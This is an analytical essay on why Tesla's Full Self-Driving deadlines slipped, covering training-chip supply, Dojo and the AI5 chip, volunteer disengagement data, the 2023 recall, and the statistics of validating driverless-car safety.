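The supply of in-car computers was not holding self-driving back. By the end of 2021 Tesla had more than a million cars with its HW3 computer, and none was driverless. If the software had worked and computers had been scarce, Tesla would have had a few driverless cars and a long queue of customers waiting for theirs. A first service needs very few cars, as Waymo showed in Phoenix. Ending the chip shortage would have given Tesla more cars that still needed a supervising driver.

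### Training before Dojo

A shortage of training chips is harder to rule out, because it slows development of the software itself. Engineers run a neural network on recorded driving clips, compare its output with the right answer, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. With more chips, they can train larger networks, or train the same network faster and learn sooner whether an idea worked. But as Musk noted in January 2022, some of the work has to happen in sequence, so adding chips can't speed it up indefinitely.

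Tesla trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia first developed for video games. Karpathy described a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia A100s at the June 2021 conference where he defended the removal of radar. The cluster could perform about 1.8 billion billion operations a second (1.8 exaflops), and he believed it was roughly the fifth most powerful supercomputer in the world. By September 2022 Tesla had about 14,000 GPUs and used some 4,000 of them to label video instead of training networks. In August 2023 it switched on a cluster of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's next chip, each roughly three times as fast as an A100.

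Few carmakers had anything comparable in 2021, so a reader that year had little reason to think a lack of training chips would make Musk miss his date, and Musk did not mention a shortage.

### Dojo's own dates

Dojo was Tesla's attempt to build a training computer from chips of its own design. Tesla presented the chip, the D1, in August 2021 and planned to combine 3,000 of them into a machine called the ExaPOD, with about 1.1 exaflops. That is about 60% of the capacity of the Nvidia cluster Karpathy had described two months earlier, so even if it had arrived on time, one ExaPOD would have been only a useful addition.

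| Date of statement | What Tesla or Musk said about Dojo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | In operation in 2022 | Prototypes in 2022 |
| January 2022 | "Something useful" by summer 2022; perhaps better than GPUs in 2023 | Tesla showed a prototype in September 2022 and kept buying Nvidia's chips |
| September 2022 | First ExaPOD by the end of March 2023 | Tesla announced the start of production in July 2023 |
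| June 2023 | 100 exaflops of training capacity by October 2024 | About 80 in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from Nvidia's chips |

Musk was more careful about Dojo than about FSD. In MarketBeat's transcript of the January 2022 call, he said that success was not certain. He had set a sensible test for Dojo, that the FSD team, then running the GPU cluster, would have to ask for it instead. He also correctly called the GPU cluster "a moving target". On the usual measure for training, a D1 was slightly faster than an A100 but only about a third as fast as an H100, which Nvidia was already selling when Tesla began producing Dojo.

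An investor asked on that call whether reaching Level 4 in 2022 depended on Dojo, and Musk said it did not. *Musk Says FSD Will Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (Mihalascu, 2022) quotes Musk's earlier answer on the call: "Dojo is not needed for Full Self-Driving." Musk described Dojo as a way to cut the cost of training on video, which might also speed up improvement.

Eighteen months later, on the July 2023 earnings call, Musk said Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it, and added, "if they could deliver us enough GPUs, we might not need Dojo". He also said that year that training capacity was limiting FSD's progress. His earlier and later positions on Dojo are compatible, since both treat it as a substitute for Nvidia's chips. But the market had changed, because after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, every large technology company wanted the same chips.

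The chip shortage Musk described in 2023 can't excuse the dates for 2021 and 2022. It is also a weak excuse for the 2023 date, because he repeated that date on the same call where he said Nvidia could not supply enough chips. Someone who knows that an essential input is scarce should give a later date, or at least make the date conditional on getting enough of it.

### What analysts made of it

Some specialists expected a great deal from Dojo. In August 2021, before Tesla had built the design in quantity, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that its design and packaging gave it an order-of-magnitude advantage over competing AI hardware. In September 2023 Adam Jonas, who covered Tesla for the investment bank Morgan Stanley, estimated that Dojo could add up to $500 billion to the company's value, partly by bringing robotaxis into use sooner.

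Jonas had good reason to expect that cheaper and more plentiful training would speed up improvement, but he assumed that Tesla would get Dojo working at scale and that a lack of training was holding FSD back. Early in 2023 the research firm Guidehouse Insights ranked Tesla last of 16 developers of automated driving. Its analyst Sam Abuelsamid had long doubted that Tesla could automate driving with cameras alone, and if he was right, a bigger training computer would not have solved the problem.

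Dojo failed on the first assumption. The Express Tribune reported that Tesla closed the project in August 2025, after about 20 of its staff had left for a start-up, DensityAI. Musk said it made no sense to develop two quite different chip designs at once, and Engadget's *Tesla shuts down in-house Dojo AI supercomputer project* concluded that Tesla would now rely heavily on Nvidia for training. Tesla has since revived the Dojo name. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* describes a planned training chip that uses stacks of separate memory, whereas the original design relied on fast memory within the chip.

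### When training chips stopped being scarce

The second assumption is easier to check now that Tesla has its chips. In April 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla was "no longer training-constrained". The company had the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s, and he expected 85,000 by the end of the year. Late in 2024 Tesla finished installing about 50,000 at its Texas factory, in a cluster named Cortex. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* gives the equivalent of 81,000 for the third quarter of 2025, so the chips also arrived later than Musk had said.

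Even when chips were scarce, they were not always what limited Tesla. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla to his other companies, X and xAI. The Nvidia emails it cited dated from December 2023, the month of Tesla's last missed deadline. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on because the building for them was not finished. If so, the unfinished data centre was holding Tesla back more than a shortage of chips.

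The software improved after 2024, but Tesla had also replaced most of its hand-written driving code with one large network, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the extra chips. In January 2025, nine months after Musk declared the shortage over, Fortune (2025) still found FSD far short of what a robotaxi needs. Tesla's first taxis without an employee aboard came a year later.

According to Musk's statements, training capacity was scarce between some point in 2023 and April 2024, which is at most about 15 months. Even if FSD had made no progress in that time, the shortage would explain only about 15 of the 59 months by which the 2021 promise is overdue. Limited training capacity probably slowed FSD, but it was one of several constraints.

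### AI5 and the cars that will not get it

A new chip can lead to a new deadline. Musk has promised that AI5, the successor to AI4, will have about ten times the raw computing power, or up to 50 times the performance on some tasks if Tesla designs the chip and software together.

| Date of statement | Musk's plan for AI5 |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | In cars in the second half of 2025 |
| August 2025 | Production at the end of 2026 |
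| November 2025 | Enough for Tesla's car factories by mid-2027 |
| April 2026 | Design finished; not immediately needed in cars |
| November 2026 | Robots and training computers first; cars stay on AI4 |

Electrek's *Tesla delays next-gen AI5 chip to mid-2027* (2025) attributes the delay to Tesla needing several hundred thousand finished boards before it could switch a production line to AI5. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* gives April 2027 for the start of volume production, 16 months after the end of 2025. 钛媒体's *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* gives the same month for the chip's arrival in Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla gives no date for cars. Faisal's *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026) reports that when someone asked Musk in November when new cars would get AI5, he answered, "Cars will remain at AI4". AI6, which Samsung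 is to make under a $16.5 billion contract, is further off, and Tesla had given no production date for it when it signed the contract.

The present robotaxi plans therefore do not depend on AI5. Electrek doubted in November 2025 that AI4 could drive unsupervised at all, but two months later Tesla's Austin taxis were doing so. The Cybercab uses AI4 too. AI4 is not scarce either. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) gives Tesla's output for the third quarter of 2026 as 464,391 vehicles, or about 5,000 a day. At that rate, Tesla takes less than ten hours to build as many cars as there are robotaxis on the Texas register. However, AI4 has become more expensive, and Musk says rising memory prices have doubled the cost of making it.

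Memory has also disrupted the plan for an interim chip. In April 2026 Musk announced an improved AI4, later known as AI4.5, with twice the memory and about 10% more computing power. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026) gives its date as mid-2027, depending on Samsung. On 22 November Musk said Tesla had cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of prices (刘, 2026, *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD*). Less than two weeks later The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that he had dropped the chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (2026), Tesla had switched to low-power phone memory, and the chip could not move data fast enough, which is also what limits HW3. Tesla has not confirmed the cancellation.

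If AI4 is good enough, none of this affects Tesla's date of the second quarter of 2027 for customers' cars, and a later delay could not fairly be blamed on AI5. If AI4 proves inadequate outside the taxi zones, Tesla has no replacement ready. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, relays a Taiwanese report that AI5 might not reach Tesla's cars in large numbers until 2028, because the factories that can make it are also busy with chips for Google and Microsoft. Owners would then have to wait for a new computer as well as new software, as HW3 owners do now.

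## Measuring how far the software was from driving alone

Even with a good enough computer in every car and all the training chips it wanted, Tesla could have met its dates only if its software had stopped making mistakes that drivers had to correct. The usual measure is miles per critical disengagement, the average distance a car covers before the driver takes over to prevent a likely crash or a serious traffic violation. At 200 miles, a typical American driver would have to take over for one of these reasons about once a week.

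Tesla evidently tracks how many miles its fleet drives between disengagements, but it has never published the figure. In September 2024 it began posting monthly updates with claims such as a "4x" gain on this measure. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don't do anything, give us the data*, Tesla never gave the figures behind the multiples, and it stopped the updates after two months. Outsiders have had to rely on volunteers' logs, a few road tests and a recall.

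### What counts as critical

On the FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners log their drives, a disengagement counts as critical if the driver took over for safety, for instance to avoid an accident or stop the car running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane or driving discourteously is non-critical. Tapping the accelerator lightly to speed the car up does not count as a disengagement. Volunteers log each problem on the car's screen as it happens, and Fortune (2025) reports that the site encourages them by recognising the top contributors every week.

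Drivers still have to judge what was unsafe. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a junction and the car has not yet slowed. A nervous driver brakes and logs a critical disengagement, without learning whether the car would have stopped by itself. A calmer driver waits another second, the car stops, and she logs nothing. Electrek reported that volunteers using version 12.3.6 went 28 miles between takeovers of any kind and 181 miles between critical ones, so the choice of category matters a great deal.

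The choice of roads also affects the results. Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled* reported in early 2025 that volunteers using version 13 drove 624 miles between critical disengagements on highways. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a 2026 analysis of the tracker's data, gives 217 miles for city driving. The same software would therefore look almost three times as good to a tester who moved from city streets to the freeway. Roth also found large differences between states, with 2,524 miles in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon.

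The mix of roads also changes over time. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that the off-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At version 13's rates, that shift alone would lower the combined figure from 372 miles to 349.

Finally, reporting is voluntary, and few owners do it. By December 2022, volunteers had logged 72,000 of the more than 60 million miles that owners had driven on FSD Beta, or about one mile in 830. The sample is even smaller when a new version comes out. In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles between critical disengagements for version 14, based on about 4,000 logged miles. That is five or six critical disengagements, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere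 from 300 to 2,500 miles.

Musk's approval of the tracker is weak evidence that it is roughly right, though Electrek relies on it. He praised the tracker in January 2025, when its numbers looked good for Tesla. Fortune reported that the highway figure had just risen from 85 miles to 724, and it fell to 624 as volunteers logged more driving. The tracker is good enough to distinguish 200 miles from 2,000, but not 400 from 500.

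### What the public could see from 2021 to 2023

The earliest outside judgements were about basic driving skills. When Tesla released beta 9 in July 2021, Consumer Reports gathered the views of its own engineers and of outside experts who had watched owners' videos. Selika Josiah Talbott, who studies autonomous vehicles at American University in Washington, said the cars drove "almost like a drunk driver" and struggled to stay between the lane lines. The videos can't give a failure rate, because owners post the drives they find interesting, but a car has to keep to its lane on every trip.

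On the January 2022 earnings call, Musk told investors that testers would see the improvement if they plotted their interventions per mile. Mihalascu reported that Tesla had just expanded the beta from about 2,000 cars to nearly 60,000 in one quarter. With data from that many cars, Tesla could have made a far better graph than any tester, and Electrek asked at the time why it did not release one.

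Some testers were already counting how often they took over from the software, and Taylor Ogan of the investment firm Snow Bull Capital compiled their reports. In December 2022, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data looks awful* used his figures to show that the beta went only a few miles between takeovers of any kind. That distance had fallen 54% since March and was about the same as a year earlier.

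By contrast, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose in Roth's monthly figures, from 75% in March 2022 to 91% in December. Testers may have started taking over more readily for comfort while dangerous errors became rarer, or the new people joining the beta may have driven differently from the early ones. The share reached 95% in March 2023 but fell to 82% in November. It was 86% in December, the month of Musk's last deadline, so about one logged drive in seven still included a critical disengagement.

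Tesla published crash rates instead. Teslarati, a news site friendly to the company, reported Tesla's figure for FSD Beta in 2022 as 0.31 crashes per million miles, or one in about 3.2 million miles, compared with 1.53 per million for the average American driver. Volunteers on version 11.4.4, released in 2023, had a critical disengagement every 208 miles. Together, these figures imply that drivers made about 15,000 critical takeovers for every crash. Most of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but if even one in a hundred did, drivers prevented about 150 crashes for each one that happened, and the low crash rate was mainly due to them.

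Tesla has continued to rely on this kind of evidence. Its *Article 39* page, which presents its 2026 safety studies, reports that cars using supervised FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also reports 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. These figures can help someone decide whether to use FSD while watching the road, but they don't show how often the driver had to step in.

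### The recall of February 2023

NHTSA could test the software and act on the results. On 25 January 2023, during an investigation of Autopilot and FSD, it told Tesla its concerns about the beta in four road situations and asked for a recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall the software voluntarily. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which Tesla filed a week later, covers 362,758 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars from the 2016 to 2023 model years that had the beta or were about to get it.

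In each of the four situations, the car could break traffic law before the driver stepped in:

- It could go through an intersection on a yellow light that had been showing for some time.
- It could stop too briefly at a stop sign, particularly when nobody else was around.
- It could respond badly to a change in the speed limit.
- It could drive straight on from a lane marked for turning only.

The remedy was a free wireless software update. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. NHTSA was blunter than Tesla's filing, finding that the feature "led to an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023).

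The kinds of fault in the recall are more informative than the number of cars, which includes every car with the software and doesn't measure how often the faults occurred. SAE International's *Tesla's FSD Recall Impacts AV Industry* (2023) describes the situations as common, and most commuters meet at least two of them every day. Some of the faults were also easy to fix. Making a car wait longer at a stop sign, for example, is much easier than making it notice a cyclist it has missed. Many human drivers also roll through empty stop signs, so the recall is only modest evidence that the beta was dangerous with an attentive driver. It is stronger evidence against the end-of-2023 date, because the regulator was still finding faults in everyday driving ten months before then.

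### Later versions

The table gives the volunteers' figures by version. They come from one tracker at different times, so small differences mean little.

| Version | Period | Miles per critical disengagement | Miles logged | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 2022 | 128 | Not stated | Roth |
| 11.4.4 | 2023 | 208 | Not stated | Roth |
| 12.3.6 | Mid-2024 | 181 | 24,000 | Electrek |
| 13, first months | Early 2025 | 489 | About 15,000 | Electrek |
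| 13.2.9 | Mid-2025 | 342 | 40,000 | Electrek |
| 14, first weeks | October 2025 | 732 | About 4,000 | Electrek |
| 14, all releases | June 2026 | 1,950 | Not stated | Roth |

The tracker at one point showed about 9,300 miles for the first releases of version 14, numbered 14.1, but the figure fell to about 1,640 for version 14.2, which worried people who follow the tracker. Roth tested whether the software had got worse. Leaving out inexperienced testers changed almost nothing, and 12 of the 17 testers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14 did as well or better on version 14. He concluded that the 9,300 figure had come from a few early testers on unusually clean drives, and that a realistic figure was between 1,500 and 2,000.

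He did find one bad release, 14.3.2, which brought back braking for no reason and navigation errors. The share of drives with no takeover fell from 83% on version 14.2 to 65% across version 14.3, while the share with no critical takeover stayed at 99%. By this measure the car was no more dangerous, though owners would have found it much more annoying.

### Why the last failures take longest

Engineers solve common situations first because these appear in every day's data. In April 2023 Tesla's customers were driving about a million miles a day on the beta, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Owners are Driving 1 Million FSD Beta Miles Per Day* (2023). At one critical failure every 200 miles, that fleet produces 5,000 examples a day for engineers to learn from. At one every 2,000 miles it produces 500, and at one every 700,000 miles, one or two. So each tenfold improvement leaves a tenth as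 many examples, and engineers need ten times as much driving to confirm that the next fix worked.

The failures that remain also have less in common. Thousands of cars will meet a yellow light in much the same way, but a mattress sliding off a truck in the rain happens differently each time. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail. That April, Musk wrote that Tesla had to simulate potential serious accidents for training because "we have so few in the fleet".

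More driving does not automatically solve this. Owners' total mileage on FSD rose 75-fold, from about 60 million miles in December 2022 to 4.5 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the volunteers' figure rose less than threefold, from 128 miles to 342.

In *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving unit blamed the way developers built the software. By 2021, neural networks did most of the object recognition and were taking over the prediction of what other road users would do, but engineers still wrote the planner by hand. Such a planner scores each possible path, adding penalties for things like harsh braking or passing too close to another car, and picks the path with the lowest total. When the car mishandles a new situation, an engineer adds a penalty or reweights the existing ones. There is always another rare situation to handle, and moving to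 a new city can take person-years of retuning.

Testing was slow for a related reason. A road test takes days or weeks to arrange, and the same scene never happens twice. Developers can replay a recorded drive with new software, but the other cars in the recording can't react. If the new software drives more slowly than the original car did, the recorded car behind runs into it, and the test counts a crash that would not have happened on the road.

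Jain and colleagues proposed making the whole system trainable, including the planner and the simulator, and teaching it from human driving. They expected this to take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which only ordinary people's cars with cheap sensors could supply. Tesla already had such a fleet, so their argument was encouraging for Tesla in the long run. But it didn't help predict when the software could drive alone, because the paper left open how much data the method would need and how to measure performance on rare events.

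### How many doublings a deadline needs

One way to check a deadline is to calculate how many times the software must double its miles per critical disengagement to meet it. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required miles to the current miles.

According to Electrek, Ashok Elluswamy said that unsupervised driving requires as many miles per critical intervention as humans drive between collisions, which Electrek gives as 700,000. This target is strict because it treats every critical disengagement as a crash. A looser target is Waymo's performance when it removed its safety drivers. Roth puts that at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, equivalent to 48,000 miles on the tracker's mix of roads.

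The public figure closest in date to Musk's January 2022 forecast is 128 miles, for version 10.12.2. That figure had to grow about 5,470-fold to reach 700,000 miles, which is 12.4 doublings. Musk had 339 days, so it had to double about every 27 days.

| Forecast | Starting miles | Doublings to 48,000 | Days for each | Doublings to 700,000 | Days for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, for the end of 2022 | 128 | 8.6 | 40 | 12.4 | 27 |
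| July 2023, for the end of 2023 | 208 | 7.9 | 21 | 11.7 | 14 |
| July 2025, for the end of 2025 | 342 | 7.1 | 23 | 11.0 | 15 |
| October 2026, for June 2027 | 1,950 | 4.6 | 54 | 8.5 | 29 |

Roth estimates that the software has doubled its performance about once a year. Some of his dates are wrong. He places version 11.4.4 in mid-2022, but Tesla was still sending out 11.3.5 in April 2023, and he places 13.2.9 in mid-2024, when Fortune dates it to May 2025. Correcting these dates hardly changes the long-run rate. The software went from 128 miles in 2022 to 1,950 in June 2026, which is 3.9 doublings, or one about every 13 months. But the correction makes recent progress look faster, with performance doubling every five or six months from 13.2.9 to June 2026. Even at that pace, the software would have needed more than three years to get from 128 miles to Waymo's level, rather than the eleven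 months Musk had given it.

The forecast was implausible even allowing for the poor quality of the volunteers' data. If the software in early 2022 was ten times as good as they found, it needed 3.3 fewer doublings, but the remaining 9.1 would still have had to come at one every 37 days.

The 2027 row is the least reliable in the table, because its starting figure describes customers' cars on all kinds of roads, while Tesla's date now covers only cars inside its taxi zones. The driverless taxis started running there when customers' cars were still far below 48,000 miles, presumably because the software fails much less often on the taxis' low-speed routes. In early 2025, Lambert suggested that a service in a limited area could start at 10,000 to 20,000 miles. For customers' cars everywhere, Roth's trend reaches Waymo's level around 2031, with wide uncertainty.

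### Whether a new method can make progress jump

Counting doublings assumes fairly steady progress, and Musk's defenders can reply that a better method might deliver years of improvement at once. Tesla did change its method with version 12, which reached customers in early 2024. The company replaced its hand-written code for city driving, more than 300,000 lines by Tesla's count, with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, an approach engineers call end-to-end driving. Tesla extended it to highways with version 13.

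The tracker showed no jump in miles between critical disengagements with version 12. It recorded 208 miles for version 11.4.4 and 181 for 12.3.6. The monthly share of drives without a critical disengagement rose from 86% in December 2023 to 96% in February 2024, but that only reversed the decline since the previous March. Musk then promised five to ten times as many miles per intervention from version 12.4, which Tesla never released widely. The first reports on 12.5 showed 331 miles, but Electrek later put the average across all 12.5 updates at 183.

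Version 13 went 2.7 times as far as 12.5, though Tesla had claimed five to six times. Much of the gain was on highways, where Tesla made a one-time switch to the method it already used in the city. Version 14 then went nearly six times as far as 13.2.9. The new method therefore seems to have worked, as Jain and colleagues predicted, but the large gains came in the second year after Tesla adopted it.

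Full Self-Driving improved about ninefold over the three years from version 11.4.4 to version 14. For the January 2022 forecast to come true, it had to match Waymo by improving 375-fold within a year, and Tesla had not yet replaced the hand-written planner. Someone who expects a sudden improvement has reason to hope, but can't put a date on it until the new method is running and its effect has been measured.

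Tesla now claims its biggest improvement so far, saying that the new image-processing network in version 15 improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold. It began sending version 15 to early users on 21 November 2026 and plans a wider release in December. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, points out that Tesla doesn't say what baseline it used for the 25-fold figure. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, relays Electrek's estimate that the improvement would mean roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, about the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers.

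If version 15 falls short of its advertised multiple by as much as version 13 did, it will drive about 24,000 miles between critical disengagements. That would still be a very large gain for one release, but even Teslarati has remarked that Musk's breakthrough always seems to be one major version away. Volunteers will struggle to check the claim for version 15. At 50,000 miles per critical disengagement, they would have to log about 250,000 miles to see five, which is six times the distance they had logged on version 13.2.9. Tesla's customers were driving that far every six hours in 2023, so once version 15 is in wide use, the company could settle the question in a day by publishing its own count.

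## Working out the proof and permission a driverless service needs

Even if Tesla's software had become as good as a human driver in the summer of 2021, Tesla would still have had to show this before removing the human, and a run of good trips is weak evidence. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A system that crashes twice as often, once every 250,000 miles, would still complete a 100,000-mile test without a crash about two times in three. Validation means gathering enough evidence to rule out that kind of luck. A driverless deadline has to leave time for it, and for any permission the law requires.

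### Three divided by the rate

Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of no failure in one mile is 1 − r, and the chance of no failure in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

A tester wants to reject a failure rate of r or worse. At the usual 95% confidence, a car that bad must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. So e^(−rn) must be at most 0.05, which makes rn at least 2.996. The test therefore needs about n = 3/r miles without a failure.

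Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Traffic crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That figure assumes that nobody dies. After one death the test requires 4.74/r miles, or 435 million, and after two it requires 578 million. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would fail the zero-death test 19 times in 20. Even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would fail it about one time in four.

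### Why RAND also gives 8.8 billion miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death puts an upper limit on a fleet's death rate but doesn't show how far below that limit the rate is. Estimating the rate takes many more miles, because the estimate becomes more precise as the number of deaths counted grows. A count of x random events has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%, x has to be 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

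Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% safer than humans, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. To show this for deaths, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if it were only 5% safer.

| What the miles must establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
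|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates of 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo. They differ mainly because Mobileye wanted to demonstrate a 99.9% improvement and Volvo a 50% one. The paper says these models and RAND's rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That inaccuracy doesn't affect the 275 million, which comes from the exact formula, and it hardly matters when there are 96 deaths to count.

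Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe before release by test-driving alone. By March 2021, Tesla's city-streets pilot had covered 153,000 miles with people at the wheel, less than a tenth of the smallest distance in the table.

### Counting crashes that happen more often

The most obvious shortcut is to use the table's right-hand columns. Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its fleet's crash rate in a few million miles and, if the rate is low, infer that its cars will also cause few deaths.

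Estimating deaths from minor crashes is reasonable but uncertain, because automated cars have a different mix of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 19% to 56% of the share among human drivers, depending on the definitions. For collisions in which one car turns across another's path, it was 23% to 46% of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. The ratio of minor crashes to deaths for human drivers may not hold for automated cars, so a developer has to keep checking the more severe crashes as its mileage grows.

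Waymo's record shows how long it takes to gather proof of safety. Three years after opening to the public in Phoenix, it had driven about 7 million miles without a driver, enough for a first comparison of injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It compared Waymo's crashes, taken from federal reports, with a human benchmark built from police records for the same places and the same types of road and vehicle. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. The study was also the first of its kind to cover enough miles for conclusions about serious injuries.

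The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while automated fleets had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. To make the reports comparable, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

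With 64 crashes, the margin of error is about 25%, so Waymo's true rate is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. The results varied widely by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles.

Injury figures make driverless cars look safer than they are, because the cars are often empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard who could be hurt. Jang found nobody inside the automated car in 52% of driverless crashes, and those empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Insurance claims for damaged property don't depend on who was aboard, and Waymo still does better than human drivers on them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational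 Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer of these claims than for human drivers, and 86% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles, over which the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the RAND figure requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a row of stopped cars in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who were not to blame. After almost six years of public service, Waymo, the leading developer, still can't show from its mileage alone that its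 cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that the miles are all on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so the results don't apply to other kinds of road.

### Simulation and behaviour tests

Another way to reduce test miles is to make dangerous moments happen more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan propose two tests that an outside body could run without access to a developer's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), they compare the first to a driving-licence test. The car faces known situations, such as another car cutting in, at several levels of difficulty.

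The second test puts the car's software in simulated traffic where other drivers make dangerous moves unusually often, then corrects for the exaggeration. If sudden cut-ins happen 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate from far fewer miles, as long as the simulated drivers otherwise behave realistically. In ordinary simulated traffic, the team's simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

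*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports the results of both tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 situations. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. In the traffic simulation it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulation also uncovered a fault that made the car freeze in a roundabout, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

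Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with FSD version 12.5.5 on a track, where it faced an oncoming car turning left and a child-sized dummy crossing the road. It passed all ten cases. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small and the Tesla was travelling at only 20 miles an hour. A system that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about one time in eighteen.

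These methods don't test how well a car sees, which is an important omission for a company that relies on cameras. In the simulation, the researchers told Autoware where every other vehicle was, so they tested only its decisions. A Tesla that fails to notice a pedestrian in sun glare could still do well in such a test. Simulated camera images could test this too, but only if they reproduce glare, fog and dirt accurately enough. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* describes a method that needs even less testing and estimates a crash rate from only 118 test cases. Its result depends heavily on how well the researchers weight each case to represent real driving.

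### Starting small

The remaining shortcut is to launch before the proof is complete, but with few enough cars that a mistake does limited harm. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day cover 1.8 million miles in a year. If they had no crashes, that would be enough to show that they crash no more often than human drivers. If they were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of a death during that year would be about one in fifty.

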